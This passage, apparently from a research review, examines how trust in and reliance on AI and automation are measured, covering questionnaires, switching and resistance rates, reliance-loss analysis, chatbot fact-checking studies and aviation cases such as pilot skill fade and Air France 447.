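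The main objection is that the second factor may come from how the items are worded. Every distrust item is negative and every trust item is positive, and people sometimes answer negative statements differently whatever the subject. Razin and Feigh warn against factors that rest only on this kind of split, and McGrath and colleagues couldn't rule it out. Scharowski and colleagues accept wording as a possible explanation, but argue that theory supports the distinction between trust and distrust. They also note that positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, each pair of correlations would differ only in sign.

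That evidence is weaker than it looks, because some people tend to choose high numbers on any question. This habit would make all four correlations more positive, which is the pattern in the data. Adding positively worded distrust items and negatively worded trust items would better test whether the answers group by meaning or by wording.

Until someone settles this, reporting two scores seems sensible. It takes no extra questions, and readers can calculate the single score from the two but not the reverse.

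### What happens when researchers edit the items

A validation study supports only the questions its participants answered, and researchers often change those questions. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they use, and note that few check the altered version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers this scale, states that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undo its validation.

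Even small changes in wording may matter, because people judge the same technology differently depending on whether it is called an algorithm, a computer program or AI. Both recent validation studies changed the original wording. Scharowski and colleagues replaced "system" with "AI", and the short form refers to "the AI assistant". Their results are therefore better evidence for those wordings than for the original.

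Dropping items changes the numbers more visibly. For the safely driven vehicle in the table, a team using the full scale would report 4.5 out of 7, while a team that left out the five distrust items would report 4.1 from the same people's answers. Someone comparing the two reports might conclude that the second team's participants trusted the vehicle less.

Razin and Feigh counted 62 different trust questionnaires. In about a third of the experiments they reviewed, researchers had developed their own questionnaire instead of using an existing one, often borrowing items from others. Only 17% of the questionnaires that treat trust as one quantity came with any evidence of both reliability and validity, compared with 54% of those that divide it into several. When two studies that use different questionnaires disagree, it can be hard to tell whether people's trust differed or only the questions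 did.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the survey's original version is skewed towards positive ratings. A score above the midpoint of 4 is therefore not good evidence that someone trusts a system more than they distrust it. Comparisons between groups that answered the same version are safer.

### Measuring trust while people work

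Trust can change within minutes, for example after a system makes an obvious mistake. To track these changes, researchers often ask one question repeatedly, because stopping people to answer 12 questions each time would interrupt their work and might change how they feel about the system. Razin and Feigh found that about an eighth of the experiments they reviewed used a single question, and they cite Körber's warning that such simple measures vary a lot from one occasion to the next.

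If random error gives each answer a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single ratings has a standard deviation of 1.4 points from error alone. This falls to 0.8 when each rating is the average of the three-item form and 0.4 when it is the average of all 12 items, provided the errors are independent. A drop from 5 to 4 in one clerk's single rating is therefore weak evidence that the clerk's trust has fallen. The same drop in the average of 50 clerks would be strong evidence, because the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation from error of only about 0.2 points.

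Other measures can be taken without interrupting people. Eye trackers record where someone looks and how wide their pupils are. Electrodes on the skin measure its electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity. Researchers try to infer trust from these signals. For instance, an operator may look at a system less often if they trust it, or sweat more if they are worried about it.

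Both signals can have causes unrelated to trust. A clerk may stop looking at the payments agent's log because the phone keeps ringing, and may sweat because of a deadline. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, argue that the physiological measures considered suitable for pilots all track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

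Workload is especially hard to separate from trust because each can affect the other. Ranes and colleagues cite research in which a heavier workload increased people's trust in automation, and other research in which people reported a heavier workload as their trust in an unreliable system fell. Pupils often widen with mental effort, so wider pupils could accompany either more trust or less. An experimenter can make the system less reliable and see how the signal changes, but the system's errors also create work for whoever has to correct them. A fair test needs a comparison group that gets the same extra work while the system stays reliable.

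### Trust scores and pilots' use of automation

Ranes and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested whether trust scores predict what pilots do. Seventeen Army aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, completed four simulated trials of roughly five minutes each. In each trial they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, and prompts suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

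Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation, and after each trial they filled in the 12-item scale. Those who reported more general trust also gave higher ratings after the trials. But neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they followed the prompts.

The task and the workload mattered more. Aviators handed resource management over to automation themselves in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload as high. Automation also tended to stay on longer when they had started it themselves than when a prompt had suggested it. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that control matters to pilots.

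They call the result a "belief-behavior gap". The study is too small to show that trust has no effect. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and a study this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about four times out of five. The repeated trials add some information about the ratings given after each one, but none about general trust. The aviators also used the 70% and 90% reliable automation about equally, so there may have been little variation in use for trust to explain. But the same sample was large enough to detect the effects of task and workload, so any effect of trust was probably weaker.

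In McGrath and colleagues' online survey, trust scores explained much of what people said they would do, but trust scores did not detectably predict what busy pilots did. The two groups differed in many ways, so busyness may not fully explain the difference. A more direct test would ask people what they intend to do and then record whether those same people rely on the system, using measures described in the next section.

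### What a score shows about a person

A trust score can show how someone feels about a system at a particular time. A company could use these scores to see whether training made its clerks more confident in the payments agent. It could also use them to find clerks who distrust the agent and ask them why, since they may have noticed errors that nobody has recorded.

A trust rating can't show whether a person's confidence in a system is justified. The aviators' ratings differed considerably, even though they all used the same automation. Participants in McGrath and colleagues' studies gave widely different scores after reading a few sentences about systems they had never used.

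Comparing the trust score with an error rate is of limited use because the two have no common unit. A rating of 5.5 out of 7 doesn't mean that the clerk expects the agent to be right 79% of the time, and no formula converts a 0.2% error rate into the appropriate rating. The company can instead ask clerks how many of the next 1,000 payments they expect to be wrong. If they say 20 and the true figure is 2, they are underestimating the agent, whatever their trust score.

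## How can one tell whether people rely on a system when they should?

A clerk may know exactly how often the payments agent is wrong and still accept its mistakes and redo its correct work. To test whether people rely on a system when they should, researchers give them advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong. In the standard experiment, a person decides alone, sees the system's advice and then decides again. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

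### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates for such experiments. Relative AI reliance, or the switching rate, is how often people end up right when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance, or the resistance rate, is how often people stay right when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas.

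Suppose a clerk judges 100 invoices as genuine or forged, with advice from a system.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the clerk does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Only the system | 20 | Switches in 14 | 14 |
| Only the clerk | 10 | Resists in 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps her wrong answer | 0 |

Her switching rate is 14/20, or 0.7, and her resistance rate is 4/10, or 0.4. Her final accuracy is 78%, better than her 70% alone but worse than the system's 80%.

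Older measures count how often people's final answers match wrong advice, regardless of what they first thought. By that count, the clerk accepted wrong advice in 16 of 20 cases and rejected right advice in 6 of 80. But in 10 of those 16 cases, she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that such counts mix up the influence of advice with mere agreement.

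Their own rates leave out the cases in which the clerk and the system agreed from the start. Agreement can also do harm if it stops someone from looking further. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people examined an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion.

The two rates need to be read together, because someone who always follows the advice has a switching rate of 1 but a resistance rate of 0. Anything that makes people follow advice more often tends to raise the switching rate and lower the resistance rate. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern with explanations that included examples. People switched to right advice more often than with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but resisted wrong advice less often than people who got no explanation. The intervals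 are wide, so both effects could be anything from tiny to large.

The rates often have wide intervals because they use only a fraction of the cases. The clerk's resistance rate is based on 10 of her 100 invoices, so its 95% interval runs from about 12% to 74%.

### Following too often, or following in the wrong cases

This clerk's results suggest both too little reliance on the system and too much. She would have done better by always following it, yet she gave in to wrong advice in 6 of the 10 cases where she had been right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this contradiction in published experiments and proposes a measure that avoids it.

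One can compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the advice, then picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right given this information, but not which one is right. A person's reliance level is how often they follow the advice when it differs from their own answer. The appropriate level is how often the ideal decision-maker would follow it in those cases.

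Suppose 18 of the clerk's 30 disagreements with the system concern routine invoices, and the system is right about 16 of them. The other 12 concern unusual invoices, and the clerk is right about 8 of those. The ideal decision-maker follows the system on routine invoices and the clerk on unusual ones.

| Decision-maker | Follows the system in | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 30 of 30 disagreements | 80% |
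| The clerk | 20 of 30 | 78% |
| Ideal, but made to follow as often as the clerk | 20 of 30 | 83.3% |
| Ideal | 18 of 30 | 84% |

The clerk is 6 points below the ideal. Reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, accounts for 0.7 points, the difference between the last two rows. Discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, accounts for the other 5.3. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the two sources could gain over the better one alone, here 4 points. The results are about 0.17 for reliance loss and 1.33 for discrimination loss.

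The clerk relies on the system slightly too much, but that is a small part of her problem. A warning that made her follow the advice a tenth less often, without helping her choose when, would lower her accuracy from 78% to 77.2%. A note that the system is weak on unusual invoices would probably help more. Based on her resistance rate of 0.4, the company might have chosen the warning.

The two approaches also treat bad luck differently. The ideal decision-maker follows the system on all 18 routine invoices, and the two she gets wrong lower her resistance rate. Her switching and resistance rates are both 0.8, even though nobody with the same information could do better. The approaches agree about someone who always follows the system, whose resistance rate is 0 and whose whole loss comes from relying too much.

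Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The original paper suggested that explanations hadn't helped because people relied on the system too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

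The weak point of this method is that someone has to estimate how well the ideal decision-maker would perform. When every case is a different text, no case repeats, so one can't observe how often the advice is right for a given case. Guo and colleagues' main estimate in effect assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the answers, which exaggerates discrimination loss. In the clerk's case, it would put the ideal at 90% and attribute the whole 12-point gap to discrimination loss. They also ran a more cautious version that groups similar cases, and report that it supports the same conclusions.

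### Are people and AI systems better together?

The clerk's result, better than a person alone but worse than the system alone, is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). That baseline is slightly too high, because whichever scored higher in an experiment probably had some luck.

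The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI system alone, the combination scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. When the AI system was better, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below it. Combinations also fell short of the better one alone in tasks where people chose between fixed options. They did better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, though the gain there could be due to chance.

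Two of the experiments show the split clearly because they used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI system with the same 73% accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the advice is wrong. People must have had some of this skill to get the bird result, because switching between two sources at random can never beat the better one. In the hotel task, they could have scored between 55% and 73% without it, by following most of the advice without checking it.

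Newer AI systems don't seem to have changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that included the AI system alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The interval overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so this isn't good evidence that combinations have got worse. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

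A company can't decide from these averages alone whether to remove the person. Most of the experiments measure accuracy, speed or quality, and a person who makes a system slightly less accurate may still stop the one transfer that would have cost $300,000. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that some decisions may require a person for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

Explanations are the most common attempt to help people decide when to follow advice. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 update linked them to larger gains over people alone, but experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested their effect more directly by comparing the same kind of advice with and without explanations. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet people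 overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### Aversion and appreciation

Other experiments test whether people tend to favour or avoid algorithms in general. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even though it was more accurate than the human forecaster.

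Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people revised their estimates more when they believed advice came from an algorithm than when they believed the same advice came from other people. They measured this by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 120 gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

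Dietvorst's and Logg's findings can both be right. Dietvorst's participants avoided a model after seeing it fail, while Logg's mostly had no record of the algorithm's errors. This suggests that clerks might trust the payments agent too much at first and too little after one memorable mistake.

Weight of advice alone can't show whether reliance was appropriate. A weight of 0.5 is too low if the advice is much better than the person's own guess and too high if it is worse.

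### Do people check a chatbot's answers?

In everyday use, people can look up what a language model writes as well as accept or reject it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three wrongly. Each answer had a web search button next to it, and a browser extension recorded which pages people opened.

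Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two opened sources other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 for none. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers, so they weren't focusing their checks on the answers that needed them. People who trusted chatbots more checked outside sources less. They also did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as expected if they followed its advice more often. But the experiment measured trust only after the questions, so the chatbot's performance may have affected the ratings.

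Opening more ordinary web pages didn't predict more correct answers, perhaps because people stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. The questions may also have contributed, since Yazan and colleagues deliberately wrote ones on which sources conflict. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The official answer was 2009, for France, but the chatbot answered 2000, when Estonia established a legal basis for access. A careful person could easily find pages supporting 2000. Checking would probably help more on questions with clear answers.

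People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. But they weren't more accurate on questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so the tools may not have caused the difference. The sample may also be unusual, since most people dropped out when asked to install the extension.

Asking people whether they rely on a system is easier than tracking their browsers, but less informative. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance and how often they followed the advice, so the self-reports explained only about 18% of the variation. That correlation is still stronger than the one Ranes and colleagues found between trust questionnaires and what pilots did.

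### Can activity logs reveal overreliance?

A company could detect overreliance without knowing the right answers if it showed in users' clicks and keystrokes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tested this idea with 77 people. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, using a chatbot that gave plausible but false information. For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in a person's final work. For the ranking, they compared each person's results with and without the chatbot.

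The researchers cut the activity logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. Some groups came mostly from people who relied too much on the chatbot, and others mostly from people who did so less. In the trip task, people who relied too much copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited the text. People who relied less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes corrected the text. They also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, people who relied too much went back to the chatbot for each item.

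Some people who relied heavily on the chatbot paused, typed a doubtful question such as "But there is no air on the moon?" and then accepted its reply. Researchers who counted logged questions as signs of careful checking would misjudge these people.

This is weak evidence for an overreliance detector. Each stretch of activity was labelled with the person's score for the whole task, so one can't tell from the logs whether a particular paste let a particular error through. The pattern of doubtful questions came from only nine people. Liu and colleagues also used their test data to decide which groups to keep, so they can't use the same data to check those groups independently. They accept that they have too little data for a predictive model, and that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour.

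Logs are probably more useful for showing that someone didn't check than for showing that they did. If a clerk approved a payment without opening the invoice, she can't have compared the two, but if she opened it for ten seconds, the log doesn't show whether she read it.

### What these measures miss

To calculate any of the reliance rates, someone must know the right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that most experiments use tasks with a fixed answer and a simple choice to accept or reject, while a language model's output may be partly right or have no single correct version. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* makes the same point about personal and moral advice.

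Rare errors make it hard to measure whether people rely on a system appropriately, even when the right answer exists. The payments agent is wrong on 0.2% of payments. If a clerk would get half of those right on her own, only one payment in 1,000 tests whether she resists bad advice. Measuring her resistance rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 such cases, or 100,000 payments. At 30 seconds each, the first decisions alone would take more than 800 hours. Planting errors shortens the test, but a clerk who sees an error every few minutes may be more alert than one who sees one a week. People using Yazan's chatbot, which was wrong half the time, had unusually good reason to check its answers.

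People who decide alone before seeing the advice could treat it differently from people who see it straight away, as happens in most workplaces. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two arrangements in an experiment on predicting re-arrest and found no clear difference in accuracy, although Guo and colleagues' reanalysis casts some doubt on how similar the two were.

Most experiments are short and use people with no stake in the task. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers. Few experiments tracked how reliance changes with repeated use, so a good resistance rate in a one-hour test is weak evidence of how a clerk will rely on the agent after months of use.

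The largest gap for autonomous systems arises because they act before anyone can reconsider the decision. The payments agent has already sent the money when a clerk sees the payment, so she has no advice to accept or reject. Her reliance lies in other choices, such as what she lets the agent do, how often she checks its work and when she stops it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviewed measures of how competently people use generative AI and found no validated test of individuals that covers all the skills needed to supervise an agent. Those skills include limiting its permissions, noticing when its plan no longer fits, restoring an earlier state and getting independent evidence that it did what it reported. The search wasn't exhaustive, and Verí alone judged what each test covers.

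Asking clerks to rate their own skill would be a poor substitute. Verí combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI knowledge with their test scores and found an average correlation of 0.055, with an interval that includes zero. All three studies came from one research programme and measured general knowledge of AI, which may differ from skill at supervising an agent.

A company could instead test supervision in a simulation. It could give the agent wider permissions than the job needs and record whether the clerk narrows them, then insert bad payments and measure how many she stops before the money becomes unrecoverable. It would also have to count the good payments she stops, since a clerk who stopped every payment would catch every error.

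## When has automation weakened human oversight in aviation?

Most experiments on reliance are short, but airline pilots supervise automation throughout their careers. On a normal flight, the autopilot does most of the flying, while the pilots watch it and take over if it fails or reaches its limits.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, which people are badly placed to do. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

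People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

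Taking over is also difficult for operators who are out of practice, because they overshoot when moving a plant to a new setting and have to correct, while an experienced operator can do it smoothly. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over from a failing computer gets no such time. Since something has usually gone wrong by then, they also need more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators who still had their skills, and worried that their successors wouldn't. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

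This was mostly an argument, with little data behind it. Researchers have since tested its predictions that supervisors will lose both attention and skill.

### Why people stop checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant at a low or a high level for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

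After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people using a routine whose reliability varied. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught the missed ones very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

The contrast suggests that competition between tasks did more damage than boredom. Someone who is also steering and managing fuel has to take time from those tasks to check the gauges. If the routine seems to behave the same way every time, checking them less often is an obvious way to save effort. An earlier experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, fits this explanation. Participants looked for possible conflicts between aircraft, and some of them had a computer aid that occasionally missed one. The researchers expected people with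 the aid to gradually search less and therefore miss more conflicts, especially late in the session. They found no clear sign of this, perhaps because the participants had nothing else to do.

Real pilots see far fewer malfunctions than these participants did, which probably gives them even less reason to keep checking.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and argued that complacency and automation bias have much the same cause. In both, people give less attention to evidence that could show the system is wrong. They may then miss a problem because the system raised no alarm (an omission error) or follow a wrong recommendation (a commission error). Complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't remove complacency. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias, and working in a team didn't reliably prevent it either.

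Checking automation less often can be sensible, although the word "complacency" suggests carelessness. A check is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs the effort, so a person should check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. To show that a pilot checked too little, a researcher has to know how much checking the situation called for and what the pilot did with the time saved. Missed failures are still a problem for an airline that relies on its pilots to detect them.

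### More automation, harder takeovers

One common scheme divides a task into four stages that can be automated: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a collision warning system, these would be displaying nearby aircraft, predicting a collision, telling the pilot to climb, and climbing.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and checked whether results improved or worsened as automation increased. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if results always improve with more automation, −1 if they always worsen, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

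| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance while it worked and worsened it when people had to take the task back. The improvement was more consistent. In the nine experiments where the automation failed, people took over less well with more automation in five, about equally well in three and better in one. The statistical tests were one-sided, meaning they counted only effects in the expected direction. A two-sided test of the takeover result would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold.

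The harm seemed to increase most when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments compared these two levels of automation, and the average tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for takeovers. People who still have to choose what to do have a reason to keep track of the situation, which may be why they cope better when the automation stops. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the published table has no takeover result for the other four.

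Onnasch and colleagues recommend that people continue to help choose actions wherever failing to take over from the automation would have serious consequences. The recommendation is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't show how large the loss in performance is, because a rank correlation (tau) of −1 could come from a small loss or a disastrous one. Also, most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose evidence comes from nuclear control-room simulators, doubt that such results can predict what happens in complex workplaces.

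An example with invented numbers shows why the size matters. Suppose an airline replaces an automated system that fails on one flight in 100 with one that fails on one flight in 1,000. Crews caught 90% of the old system's failures, but they monitor the new one less often and catch only 30% of its failures.

| Per 10,000 flights | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Failures caught by the crew | 90 | 3 |
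| Failures not caught | 10 | 7 |

The new system is ten times as reliable, but uncaught failures fall only from 10 to 7. They would have fallen to 1 if crews had stayed as alert as before, so reduced alertness cancels most of the possible safety gain. If the new system had failed on one flight in 500, crews would have missed 14 failures, more than they missed with the old system.

Pilots would also have far fewer chances to learn. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year would encounter one failure every two years with the new system, compared with five a year with the old one.

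### Which flying skills fade

A pilot who notices a failure immediately may still handle it badly. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this with 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots flew some phases of flight with the autopilot, some by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and some by hand without it. They also had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. In three other tests, the experimenters secretly disabled an instrument's failure warning before the instrument failed.

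| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course by hand, without the flight director, on arrival | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Hold the assigned speed under the same conditions | 7 of 48 attempts |
| Set the final course for landing without the flight computer | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Abandon the landing at the correct point | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Hold altitude when the altimeter is faulty | 12 of 16 pilots |
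| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings are wrong | 15 of 16 pilots |

Pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even though only 2 of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and flight director off. They had much more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position, deciding what came next and working out which instrument was wrong. Only one pilot navigated the whole route without a significant error. Fifteen of the 16 set the radio beacons correctly, so forgetting how to use the equipment doesn't explain the errors. Pilots made the serious mistakes when they didn't consult the chart or work out their position, which the flight computer normally does for them.

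In the altimeter test, every pilot said that something was wrong, but five didn't look at the other altimeters, which were working. All five then strayed from their assigned altitude. If pilots had been scored only on whether they noticed the fault, these five would have received full marks.

The experiment also connects skill with attention. About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots get some practice while the computer navigates only if they follow along.

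With only 16 pilots, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Some pilots may also be less attentive in general, which would link mind-wandering to errors even if no skill had faded. The study didn't compare them with pilots who rarely use automation, so nobody knows how these 16 would have done earlier in their careers. The test was harder than a real flight in one respect, because the copilot worked for the experimenters and was told not to point out problems.

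*Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots each flew one manual landing approach without a flight director. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school did.

The two results could both be correct. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as being more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, so a pilot whose flying had become less precise could still pass. The larger study measured average deviation, so it could detect a smaller decline. But long-haul pilots make fewer flights a month than short-haul pilots, so the difference between them could come from flying less often as well as from using more automation.

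### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes a crew that suddenly had to take over from automation that had been working normally.

The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02 a.m. to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. At 2:10:05 the aircraft's airspeed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The autopilot switched itself off, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, a mode that lacks the normal protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering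 the nose.

The aircraft had been in steady flight, so holding roughly the usual nose angle and engine power would have kept it safe until the readings recovered, which took about a minute at most. Instead, the copilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot recognised the stall.

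The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was in a stall that lasted until it hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

The BEA lists several causes of the accident that followed the loss of airspeed readings. The control inputs destabilised the flight path, the crew didn't connect the lost readings with the relevant procedure, and the second copilot was late to notice that the aircraft was off its path. The crew then recognised neither the approaching stall nor the stall itself. The copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

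The Air France accident fits Bainbridge's account of taking over from automation, because the crew had to fly by hand in conditions where they had no practice while also diagnosing a fault. Complacency explains little of the accident, since the crew knew straight away that the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study faced a similar fault, and 15 of 16 followed the false readings until a stall warning sounded. Half of them then triggered between 4 and 13 warnings before they resolved the problem. However, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, so the Air France crew's response was not typical of that group.

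The aircraft's design made the problem harder to diagnose. Its computers ignored airspeed readings below a certain level, so the stall warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall. It could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Flying's *The Final Chapter* notes that the investigators asked for better pilot training, clearer instrument displays and a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds. BEA made 41 recommendations in all.

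No one can establish how much the crew's years of flying with automation contributed. Pilots with more practice flying by hand at cruising altitude might have held the aircraft steady, but the same crew might also have coped if the probes had resisted ice or the stall warning had been consistent.

### What accident records can't show

BEA also studied other flights on which A330s and the similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. Those crews kept or regained control and landed, so their flights drew much less attention than flight 447. Using accidents to judge human oversight generally has this problem, because investigators learn a great deal about a takeover that failed and usually know little about those that worked. As with incident reports about AI agents, no one can calculate a failure rate without the number of successes.

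For its 2013 review of automation in airline cockpits, an FAA working group used observers' records of thousands of ordinary flights as well as accident and incident reports. It concluded that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. It also concluded that pilots frequently deal with risks before they cause harm, and that the aviation system depends on their doing so. Accident reports contain plenty of evidence for the first conclusion but almost none for the second.

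Meanwhile, flying has become much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had a one in 350,000 risk of death per boarding between 1968 and 1977, and a one in 13.7 million risk between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by about 97% while automation took over much of the flying.

This is strong evidence against any claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, but weaker evidence about how well pilots supervise the automation. Engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training improved over the same decades. Automation can also prevent many more accidents than it causes while leaving pilots less prepared for the remaining ones. In the invented example above, uncaught failures fell by 30% even though the crews had become much worse at catching failures.

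Accidents are now so rare that a decline in pilots' skill could stay hidden for years. If crews normally lost control after a failed takeover about once a year, and a loss of skill tripled that rate, we would expect three such accidents a year. But even with no change in skill, three or more would occur in about 8% of years. Testing a random sample of pilots in simulators, as *Flying the Needles* did, is a faster way to detect a decline.

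### Which remedies have worked?

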